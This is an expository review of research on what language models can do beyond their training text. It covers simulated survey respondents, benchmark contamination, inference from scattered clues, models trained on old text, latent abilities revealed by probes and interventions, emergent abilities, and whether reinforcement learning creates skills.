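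A simulation of a population can get the average right while losing the variety. Suppose 60% of people would choose one option and 40% the other. An ideal predictor would reproduce that split at a temperature of 1, but near 0 it would almost always choose the first option. Post-training that rewards a single best answer could have a similar effect. In 2026 work cited by Oh and Gobet, Binz and others found that post-training made many kinds of models behave less like people. Centaur, which was trained only to predict, reproduced the mixture of strategies that people use in one learning task.

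In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and post-trained models play economic games. How often players changed their choice from one round to the next varied more among people than among repeated runs of any model. Bickley warns that simulated opinion surveys may likewise understate disagreement and minority views. The *Nature* study also found somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican respondents than for others. For such reasons, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) say in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* that simulated respondents are unreliable replacements for people, and they propose combining simulated answers with real data.

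Forecasts for individuals are less accurate than forecasts for averages, where errors about different people can cancel out. The title of a 2026 study fairly summarizes its result: *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions*.

A model may also fail to act on what it can predict. In one game that Sohail and colleagues used, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and a computer program plays the employer, who chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round, well below what people earned. When prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it averaged 27.8, about the same as people. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance, so better play did not always come from predicting the opponent's choices correctly. GPT-5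 matched people without the special prompt, and in a version of rock-paper-scissors it beat them.

Winning such a game is still a narrow social skill, and the ability to anticipate people can be used for harm as well as good. The *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to be vaccinated. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing set.

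## How far do abilities reach beyond what the training text contains?

When Kosinski tested GPT-4 on stories about beliefs, he used new ones because the old ones might have been in the model's training data. Researchers call it contamination when test questions or their answers appear in the training data. Contamination undermines most claims that a model can go beyond its training text, because a correct answer may just be memorized.

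Few outsiders can check for contamination, since most companies keep their training data secret. The companies mostly search for matching strings of text. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a test question, and GPT-4's for runs of 50 characters. Both methods can miss a reworded question.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such searches miss. They searched the public training data of Olmo 3, covering all of its post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, for semantic duplicates. These are training items that are worded differently from a test question but teach what is needed to answer it. For example, one test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does the same job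 with different code. They used a language model to judge which of the closest matches were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from CodeForces programming contests. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

The team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test based on short stories, to measure how much such duplicates raise scores. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on those questions and on the other half, which the model had not practised. It did not rise on a separate set of detective puzzles, though the model scored so close to chance on these that the comparison is weak. Duplicates still added about 10 points on unpractised questions when they made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the team's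 estimate of how common they naturally are. Training on texts that resembled the questions without duplicating them hardly helped.

The practice therefore carried over to new questions, but apparently only to those built on the same pattern, which Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization. Writing new test questions doesn't prevent this if they follow the old template. Training on the test itself can have a similarly large effect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights averaged 42.5% on six tests after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after fine-tuning on a similar number that included the test questions. On two of the tests, the contaminated model beat one fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples.

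A semantic duplicate in the training data undermines some claims about a model's abilities but not others. A programmer who has practised a routine exercise such as flattening a list can do it, and Ruis and colleagues found that models learn methods from similar examples. But a high score on MBPP cannot show that a model can write programs unlike any it has read. Testing that requires tasks whose answers cannot be in the training data, such as questions about facts the researchers made up.

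### Facts that no document states

A text can imply a fact without stating it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer such a fact when the clues are spread over thousands of training documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to state distances, such as 16,900 kilometres between Sydney and a place called "City 50337". They used this code for Paris but never identified it in the documents. Someone who knows where Sydney is can infer that City 50337 lies on a circle of that radius around it. A distance from a second known city usually leaves two possible points, and a distance from a third is enough to tell which is correct.

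The team hid five cities in this way and supplied about 5,000 distances and compass directions for each. They left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of a hidden one so that the model could not guess from a near neighbour. They also made the distances slightly inaccurate so that it could not match them with memorised figures. They then asked which city each code stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing. The model gave the right name 56% of the time. When they asked what people eat there and offered foods from neighbouring countries as alternatives, it gave the correct food an average probability of 57%.

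GPT-3.5 failed at this task when the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. They infer that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the cities during training, because a model that cannot combine the distances when they are in its prompt is unlikely to combine them from memory.

This result may be less impressive than it looks. All five hidden cities were famous, and GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about Paris, probably including roughly how far it is from other cities. Fine-tuning may only have added "City 50337" as another name for a place the model already represented.

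Another of the team's tasks is harder to explain that way. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on individual input-output pairs from 19 functions, each labelled with a random string of letters. The model could then write Python definitions for most of the simple functions, such as $x + 14$, and work backwards from an output to the input. It also did well with functions that are unlikely to be common in text, such as $x + 883$. But it did poorly on functions that both multiply and add, and only slightly better than the baseline when it had to apply one function after another.

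Models could also combine evidence from many random events. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers trained each model on one of these two coins, then measured the probability it gave to "0.8". These probabilities correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4. However, the models were not very accurate when they had to give an answer. They also did poorly, though better than the baseline, when the data switched at random between two unlabelled functions and they had to identify both.

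Treutlein and colleagues describe models' ability to infer a fact from clues in their training data as unreliable. They fine-tuned post-trained chatbots on data consisting entirely of clues. In pretraining, the clues would be scattered among a vast number of irrelevant documents, which could make the inference harder, although the greater variety might help. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which models could describe a behaviour that fine-tuning had taught them by example.

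### Python for a model from 1930

GPT-3.5's training text included plenty of geography and arithmetic, so only the names of the hidden cities and functions were new. Levine and colleagues went further with talkie, their model trained on text from before 1931, when digital computers did not yet exist. It has 13 billion weights, and its training text was 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Telling a current chatbot to behave as if it were 1930 would not be a substitute, because such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out.

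Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin", a model with the same design and amount of computation, but trained on web pages. The twin did better on standard tests overall. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead on tests of knowledge, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The team suspects that poor scans explain part of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, a model trained on old texts transcribed by ordinary scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

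For the Python test, the team compared pairs of old-text and modern models trained with increasing amounts of computation. The prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The score, called pass@100, is the chance that at least one of the attempts is correct. If every attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

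$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that is right only 1% of the time would therefore have a pass@100 of 63%. Even on this generous measure, the old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, which were trained on code from the web. Their scores rose slowly but steadily with more training computation.

One of the correct programs decoded a shift cipher like those in McCoy and colleagues' tests of GPT-4. The prompt contained the function that encodes a message, and the model had to write the one that decodes it. The model copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions.

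One such success is slight evidence, because a program that copied the function and altered characters at random might also produce the minus sign within a hundred attempts. Comparing talkie with such a program would show how much talkie's training had helped. Still, ciphers and subtraction are much older than 1931, so the model may have learned what decoding requires from its training text and picked up the notation from the prompt. In that case, it would have transferred only an idea that its training text already contained.

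Levine and colleagues say the ability is still far from notable. In April 2026 they were training a model comparable to GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. But in September *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie, with 13 billion weights, as one of the largest models of its kind. Other projects have trained smaller models, such as the Ranke-4B family, which has 4 billion weights and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 (cited in *Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026). So nobody knows whether the slow improvement at Python continues in much larger models.

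### Later knowledge in old text

Tests of this kind depend on keeping later text out of the training data, and talkie's developers did not fully succeed. The model can name the president of the United States in 1936 and some of the laws he signed. It also has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such information can come from misdated files, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

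In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found further sources of leakage when they built TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. They had to remove library stamps, web addresses and bits of web-page code from the scanned texts. An earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

Both teams checked their cutoffs by measuring a model's loss, in bits per byte of text, on short descriptions of historical events. For talkie, the average loss rises after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Luo and colleagues found that a modern Llama model's loss stays comparatively flat across the centuries. The models trained on old text therefore lack much of the knowledge from after their cutoffs, but an average over thousands of events can hide a few serious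 leaks.

Post-training can also introduce modern material. Claude graded talkie's answers during one stage and took part in its practice conversations during another. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of websites. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by building TypewriterLM's practice answers almost entirely from words in old documents.

The known leaks hardly affect the Python result, because text like a footnote about the United Nations doesn't teach programming. They matter much more in a test of whether a model can make a scientific discovery, because a single modern preface to an old physics book could reveal the answer.

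### Rediscovering modern physics

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein published in 1915. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a similar test with GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla wanted to see whether the model could reach the ideas behind quantum theory and relativity if given the evidence that led physicists to them.

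The model received considerable help. After pretraining, Hla trained it further on physics texts and then on instructions. He then used reinforcement learning on problems in which the model was given experimental results, such as the photoelectric effect, where light knocks electrons out of metal, and had to explain why nineteenth-century physics could not account for them. Hla also gave it the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, that version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test at its best point in training, and a later version did better.

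All this help makes any success hard to interpret. GPT-1900 was given a list of the odd results that mattered, which physicists around 1900 had to work out for themselves. If the rewards favoured explanations closer to the modern ones, they also passed on information from after 1900. Another of Hla's model cards, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard base model's training text included some material from after 1900, so Hla trained a separate version without it.

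*Nature* reported on these experiments in 2026. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an account of that report, describes GPT-1900's best answer. Given the photoelectric effect, the model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena were related. Even the good answer may owe something to those books, since Newton had argued that light consists of particles and nineteenth-century writers still discussed his theory.

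The failures are also weak evidence, because the model was poor at much easier science. Luo and colleagues compared base models on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing would score about 25%:

| Base model | Latest training text | Weights | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% |
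| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Some of the questions may be unfair to models trained only on old text. Even so, a model that gets about a third of school science questions right is unlikely to discover relativity. A fair test of Hassabis's proposal needs a model that is as capable as today's best but trained only on text from 1911 or earlier, and there may not be enough of that text.

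In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that a language model would fail even then. Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, he divides reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case and predicts the result. Induction collects many cases and results and infers the rule. Abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by induction, and he could not have deduced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction, and that language models have no mechanism for it. He suggests that models able to simulate physical situations consistently might provide one.

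The argument about Einstein is more convincing than the conclusion about language models. Gradient descent finds a network's weights by induction from text, but that doesn't establish what the trained network can do with a new problem. Recent mathematics also makes a sharp limit look less likely. 张 recounts that in May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT, who worked on the study of planetary orbits, called this a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions and didn't rely on brute-force search. He added that the result, unlike Einstein's leap, still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Like other results from leading models, it is only indirect evidence about pretraining.

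### Sequences that are not language

Some tests use sequences that, unlike physics books and Python programs, were not written by people for people. For example, models trained mostly on text could predict letters from hidden Markov models and compress photographs. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023), Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues had language models continue sequences produced by randomly generated grammars and attempt ARC puzzles written out as grids of numbers. The models solved some of the puzzles without further training. They kept part of this ability even when the researchers replaced the symbols with tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, so they must have relied partly on how the symbols were arranged, and not only on what the symbols usually mean.

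The same approach works for some forecasts. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023), wrote series of measurements as strings of digits and had GPT-3 and Llama 2 continue them. The forecasts were often about as good as those of models built for forecasting. Gruver and colleagues attributed this partly to the language models' bias towards simple and repetitive continuations, which suits data with daily or yearly cycles. This bias might also explain some of Llama 2's success with simulated physical systems. GPT-4 could do worse than GPT-3, partly because of how it splits numbers into tokens.

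Tan, Merrill and colleagues later questioned whether language models add anything to forecasting. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), they examined systems that combine a pretrained language model with extra parts trained on time series. When they removed the language model or replaced it with a much simpler component, the forecasts were usually as good or better. This does not contradict the zero-shot forecasts, because these systems had training data from the series they were forecasting. It does suggest that whatever language models contribute is easy to learn from the series directly.

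Transfer also works in the other direction, from artificial sequences to language and reasoning. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets the next state of each cell from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Some of the 256 possible rules soon produce a blank row or a repeating pattern, some produce patterns that look random, and a few produce intricate structures. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Zhang, Patel and colleagues trained small GPT-style networks to predict different automata, then tested how well they learned reasoning puzzles and chess moves. Networks trained on the more complex rules generally did better than those trained on very simple or highly chaotic ones.

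In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues trained networks on formal languages, such as strings of nested brackets, before training them on English. These networks needed less English text to reach the same loss, and they learned grammar better. A closing bracket has to match its opening bracket however much comes between them, just as the verb in "the keys that the man lost are here" has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer word "man". Some of the attention heads that developed during the bracket training remained important for English grammar.

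In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), briefly training a model on patterns from a more flexible kind of automaton also helped it learn language afterward. These patterns contain no words or facts, so what carries over must be ways of processing a sequence, such as looking back to the relevant item, keeping track of what is unfinished, and working out a hidden rule from examples. A network that has learned these skills from brackets or automata still has to learn vocabulary and facts about the world from text.

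## Can a model have an ability that it does not show?

When talkie fails to write a Python program in a hundred attempts, it may lack the ability, or the prompt may have failed to bring it out. The score is the same either way, so to tell which is true, researchers need a way to bring out the ability other than the ordinary prompt. Park and colleagues used two such methods in their study of small image generators, which had to draw small blue circles without having seen any in training.

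### Small blue circles

A request to one of these generators was a short list of numbers giving a size and amounts of red, green and blue. A typical blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) and a typical red was (0.6, 0.4, 0.4). The model turned the request into an internal list of numbers, $h$, which guided the drawing. A separate network classified the size and colour of the drawn object.

The team saved copies of the model throughout training and tried three methods on each. The first was an ordinary request. In "overprompting", they exaggerated the colour, going as far as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). They also intervened on the activations directly:

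$$h' = h + \alpha\, h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\, h_{\text{large}}$$

Here $h_{\text{blue}}$ and $h_{\text{large}}$ are the parts of $h$ that lie along the model's directions for "blue" and "large", and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the change.

Given ordinary requests, the models from some of the five training runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, and the others failed. Overprompting and the intervention worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. Neither the loss nor the accuracy on ordinary requests showed this change.

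Park and colleagues infer that the model learns in two phases. In the first, it suddenly learns to vary size and colour separately. Until then it tends to get only one right, whichever changes the image more. In the second, it learns to connect the request to the ability it already has. To test this, the team took the part of the fully trained model that processes the request and put it into copies from earlier in training. In some runs, ordinary requests then worked at about the same point in training as the other methods, but in others they didn't, so the evidence for the second phase is weaker.

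The comparison somewhat favours the alternative methods, because the researchers took the best of five strengths of overprompting and searched 16 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but tried only one form of the ordinary request. However, they found nothing with the same search before the transition, so searching alone cannot explain the result.

The team found a similar gap with photographs of faces. A model trained without any pictures of women in hats never drew a woman in a hat on request during 2 million training steps, but interventions could make it do so from about step 500,000. All of these were small image models. The researchers hypothesize that large generative models also acquire abilities suddenly, before prompts can elicit them.

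In language models, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) similarly reports that changing a few attention heads in pretrained models brought out abilities before they arose naturally. Signs of progress inside a model can also reflect a partly formed mechanism rather than a hidden ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed the Pythia models as they learned to continue a repeated random sequence. To do this, a model needs one kind of head that looks at the previous token and another that uses this information to find where the sequence occurred before. After about a billion tokens of training, the score for the first kind was ten times its starting level, but the second kind had barely begun to form and the models could hardly copy at all.

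### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models know more facts than they state. They put about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. If the correct answer from the dataset was missing, the researchers added it to the list. They then scored every answer and measured

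$$K = \frac{\text{right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all right–wrong pairs}}$$

Some scores were external, meaning they used only the model's output probabilities. One was the probability of writing the answer, and another was the probability of saying "True" when asked if the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe, which the team had trained on other questions, that read the model's activations for a question and answer together.

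One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The list had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer ranked higher in three of the pairs when ranked by the probability of writing each answer, in five when ranked by the true-or-false question, and in all eight when ranked by the probe.

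On average, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3, largely because the true-or-false question already worked well on Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Counting only answers with a probability below 1% lowered the share to 7.2%.

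The probe cannot have supplied these facts, because its training questions did not contain them. Luck could account for a few cases, since a random ranking would put the right answer above 99 wrong ones 1% of the time. A more serious limit is that the researchers had to supply the answer before the probe could rank it first. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the model's own 1,000 raised accuracy only from 21.2%, the score for the model's standard answer, to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer wherever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%. Much of the models' knowledge was therefore usable only if someone else supplied the answer.

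### Writing out the steps

A much simpler method, prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step, became widely known in 2022. Language models had done badly on several tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Park and colleagues recount that follow-up work used this method to raise the scores on all of those tasks by a large margin. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so Park and colleagues conclude that the models could already do the tasks.

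That conclusion needs a qualification, because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out its steps gives it more computation. Asked for 47 × 36, it can write 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, and then add them to get 1,692, reading each result before the next step. The prompt adds working space but no information about 47 or 36. Similarly, someone who can multiply on paper but not in their head has an ability, even though they would rightly fail a test of mental arithmetic.

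### Sudden jumps in ability

A related dispute concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On this account, a model that scores near zero lacks the ability.

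Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the scoring. Suppose that a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability $p$. If the answer has $n$ digits and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{\,n}$$

For a five-digit answer, steady improvement on each digit looks like this:

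| Chance of each digit being right | Chance of all five being right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The weakest of these models would probably score zero on a twenty-question test. It would appear unable to do sums, even though it gets individual digits right far more often than the 10% expected from guessing.

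Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. Accuracy at multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same outputs by how many characters were wrong, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model got the whole answer right more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One required the output to match the target exactly, and the other gave credit only if the right option was the most probable.

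The researchers acknowledge that errors in arithmetic are not independent, because one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. Partial credit is also the wrong measure for some purposes, since an accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit. But partial credit shows that a model can score zero on a strict test and still have part of the ability.

Some sudden jumps in ability remain when the scoring method changes. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers of different sizes. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data. The team trained them to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could do this and one that mostly couldn't. The two groups remained when the team replaced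 accuracy with a continuous score based on the loss. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trains only one network of each size may therefore see a sudden jump where the odds of success have risen only a little. Networks with fewer than three layers never learned the task.

Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in a language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. They made 80 copies, replaced the last attention layer and output layer of each with random numbers, and retrained the copies on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored close to 0% on a test where guessing gives 25%. A model that does worse than guessing must be failing to give answers in the required form, so the score is weak evidence of what those copies knew.

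If small models have abilities that do not show up in their scores, further training might reveal them. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Snell and others in which fine-tuning unlocked abilities that were present but inaccessible in smaller models. It is difficult to show that fine-tuning unlocked an ability rather than created it.

### When the method supplies the ability

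The nonlinear Othello probes did part of the calculation themselves, and an intervention can likewise add the ability it seems to reveal. Activations copied from a model that has already solved the problem may carry the solution with them. Even the swap in the circle experiment has this weakness, because the transplanted part came from a model that had finished its training.

For probes, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Suppose that a probe is supposed to read a word's part of speech from a model's activations. The researchers train a second probe of the same kind on nonsense, with a randomly chosen part of speech for each word, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. Nothing in the model's knowledge of grammar helps with this control task, so any success is supposed to come from the probe's own capacity to learn. They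 then calculate

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the nonsense task provides very little evidence about the model. But this check has a weakness, because the probe is not always the cause of low selectivity. A model's activations identify each word, which helps a probe learn any list of words and labels, even a random one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that did well by other tests scored 74% on the nonsense task, only 20 points below its score on the real one.

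The control also has to preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from step-by-step reasoning would give the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls.

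The equivalent check for interventions and fine-tuning is to use the same method on a model that should not have the ability, such as an untrained network or an earlier copy. The circle experiment included this check, and every method failed on copies from before the transition.

### Counting the added information

These checks suggest a practical criterion, which is how little one has to add to a model before the ability appears. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made it precise. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, they look for the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model's weights $\theta$:

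$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, and its length is the number of bits they all take up when compressed. The team tested this with school word problems on base models from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Without help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text, raised the score of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%.

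A short program that produces an ability is not enough to show that the model already had it. The rule "add 883" takes only a few bits to state, so a model that had never met it could learn it from the program. The comparison with an untrained network therefore matters here too. The best program that the team found for a randomly initialised Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights got 1.1% of the word problems right, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. There is good reason to call an ability latent when a small addition to the model produces it and similar additions to a model without the relevant training do not.

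The small blue circles meet this standard, because picking one of five strengths of overprompting takes less than 3 bits of information and did not help the earlier copies. The facts in *Inside-Out* meet it only in part. The models could recognise the right answer with the help of a probe that contained none of the facts, but the researchers would have had to supply the answer to make the models state it.

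When the addition is fine-tuning, the examples may contain far more information than the model takes from them. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count only the part that helps with new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\,\text{loss on example } i \text{ before training on it} - \text{final loss on new examples}\,\right]$$

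Suppose the losses on four examples are 6, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and the final loss on new examples is 1 bit. The model has absorbed 5 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 6 bits. If the labels are random, the expected total is zero, because memorising them does not help with new examples.

The theory also explains how a single example can have a large effect. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example is enough to show which kind of reply is wanted, and the model can already produce it. A model that could not add would need many examples. But learning the format of an answer also uses bits early in training, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer.

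*Bits That Count* reports that drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

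No particular number of bits separates drawing out an ability from teaching it, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to choose one. Their figures are upper bounds, because someone may find a shorter program. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) makes the same point about handwritten prompts, since a model may fail only because nobody has tried the right prompt. If a small addition works, that is therefore good evidence that the model nearly had the ability, but needing a large addition is much weaker evidence that the model lacked it.

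## Does later training draw out abilities or create them?

Qwen 2.5 designed rockets badly before reinforcement learning (RL), but afterward it landed them more accurately than an experienced human. The training only gave Qwen scores for its own attempts, so RL may have drawn out an ability the model already had or created a new one. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because this kind of training only works on a model that already succeeds occasionally.

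### Learning from right and wrong answers

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer automatically, by comparing it with a known solution or by running the code against tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most of the studies in this dispute use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem. In its simplest form, it gives attempt $i$ out of $G$ the score

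$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If one of eight attempts is right, it scores 0.875 and each of the others scores −0.125. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Whether this training works therefore depends on how often the model succeeds at the start. With a success rate $p$ of 0.001, the pass@k formula from the Python test, $1 - (1-p)^k$, gives a 6% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. A training run with 50,000 attempts would then contain about 50 successes, and each one makes further successes more likely. If $p$ is one in a million, a run with 100,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of producing no successes to reward.

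The same formula suggests a way to test whether RL creates abilities. If RL only makes a model choose solutions it could already produce, the model without RL should catch up when it gets enough attempts; otherwise, it should stay behind.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on models with 7 to 32 billion weights. On mathematics, they compared base models with versions whose only post-training was RL. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1%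 to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that training can improve a model's accuracy but reduce the number of problems it can solve when it pushes success rates towards the extremes. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 (the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt) is 10%, and its pass@64 (the average chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts) is 99.9%. If training raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 53%.

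For two competition problems, Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers. These answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. The trained model's answers were less varied, which explains part of its lower pass@k. But the trained model still fell behind when the researchers raised its temperature to restore the variety. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts.

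With many attempts, a model can also hit the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition used in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, so it would "solve" about 63% of the problems within 1,000 attempts. To check for luck, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the school word problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of these 25 problems, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. On similarly hard AIME problems, this was true for five of the six clear cases. The results for programming followed the same pattern, even though a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of tests. Luck therefore cannot explain most of the base model's catching up, although the researchers read the reasoning for only a few of the hardest problems.

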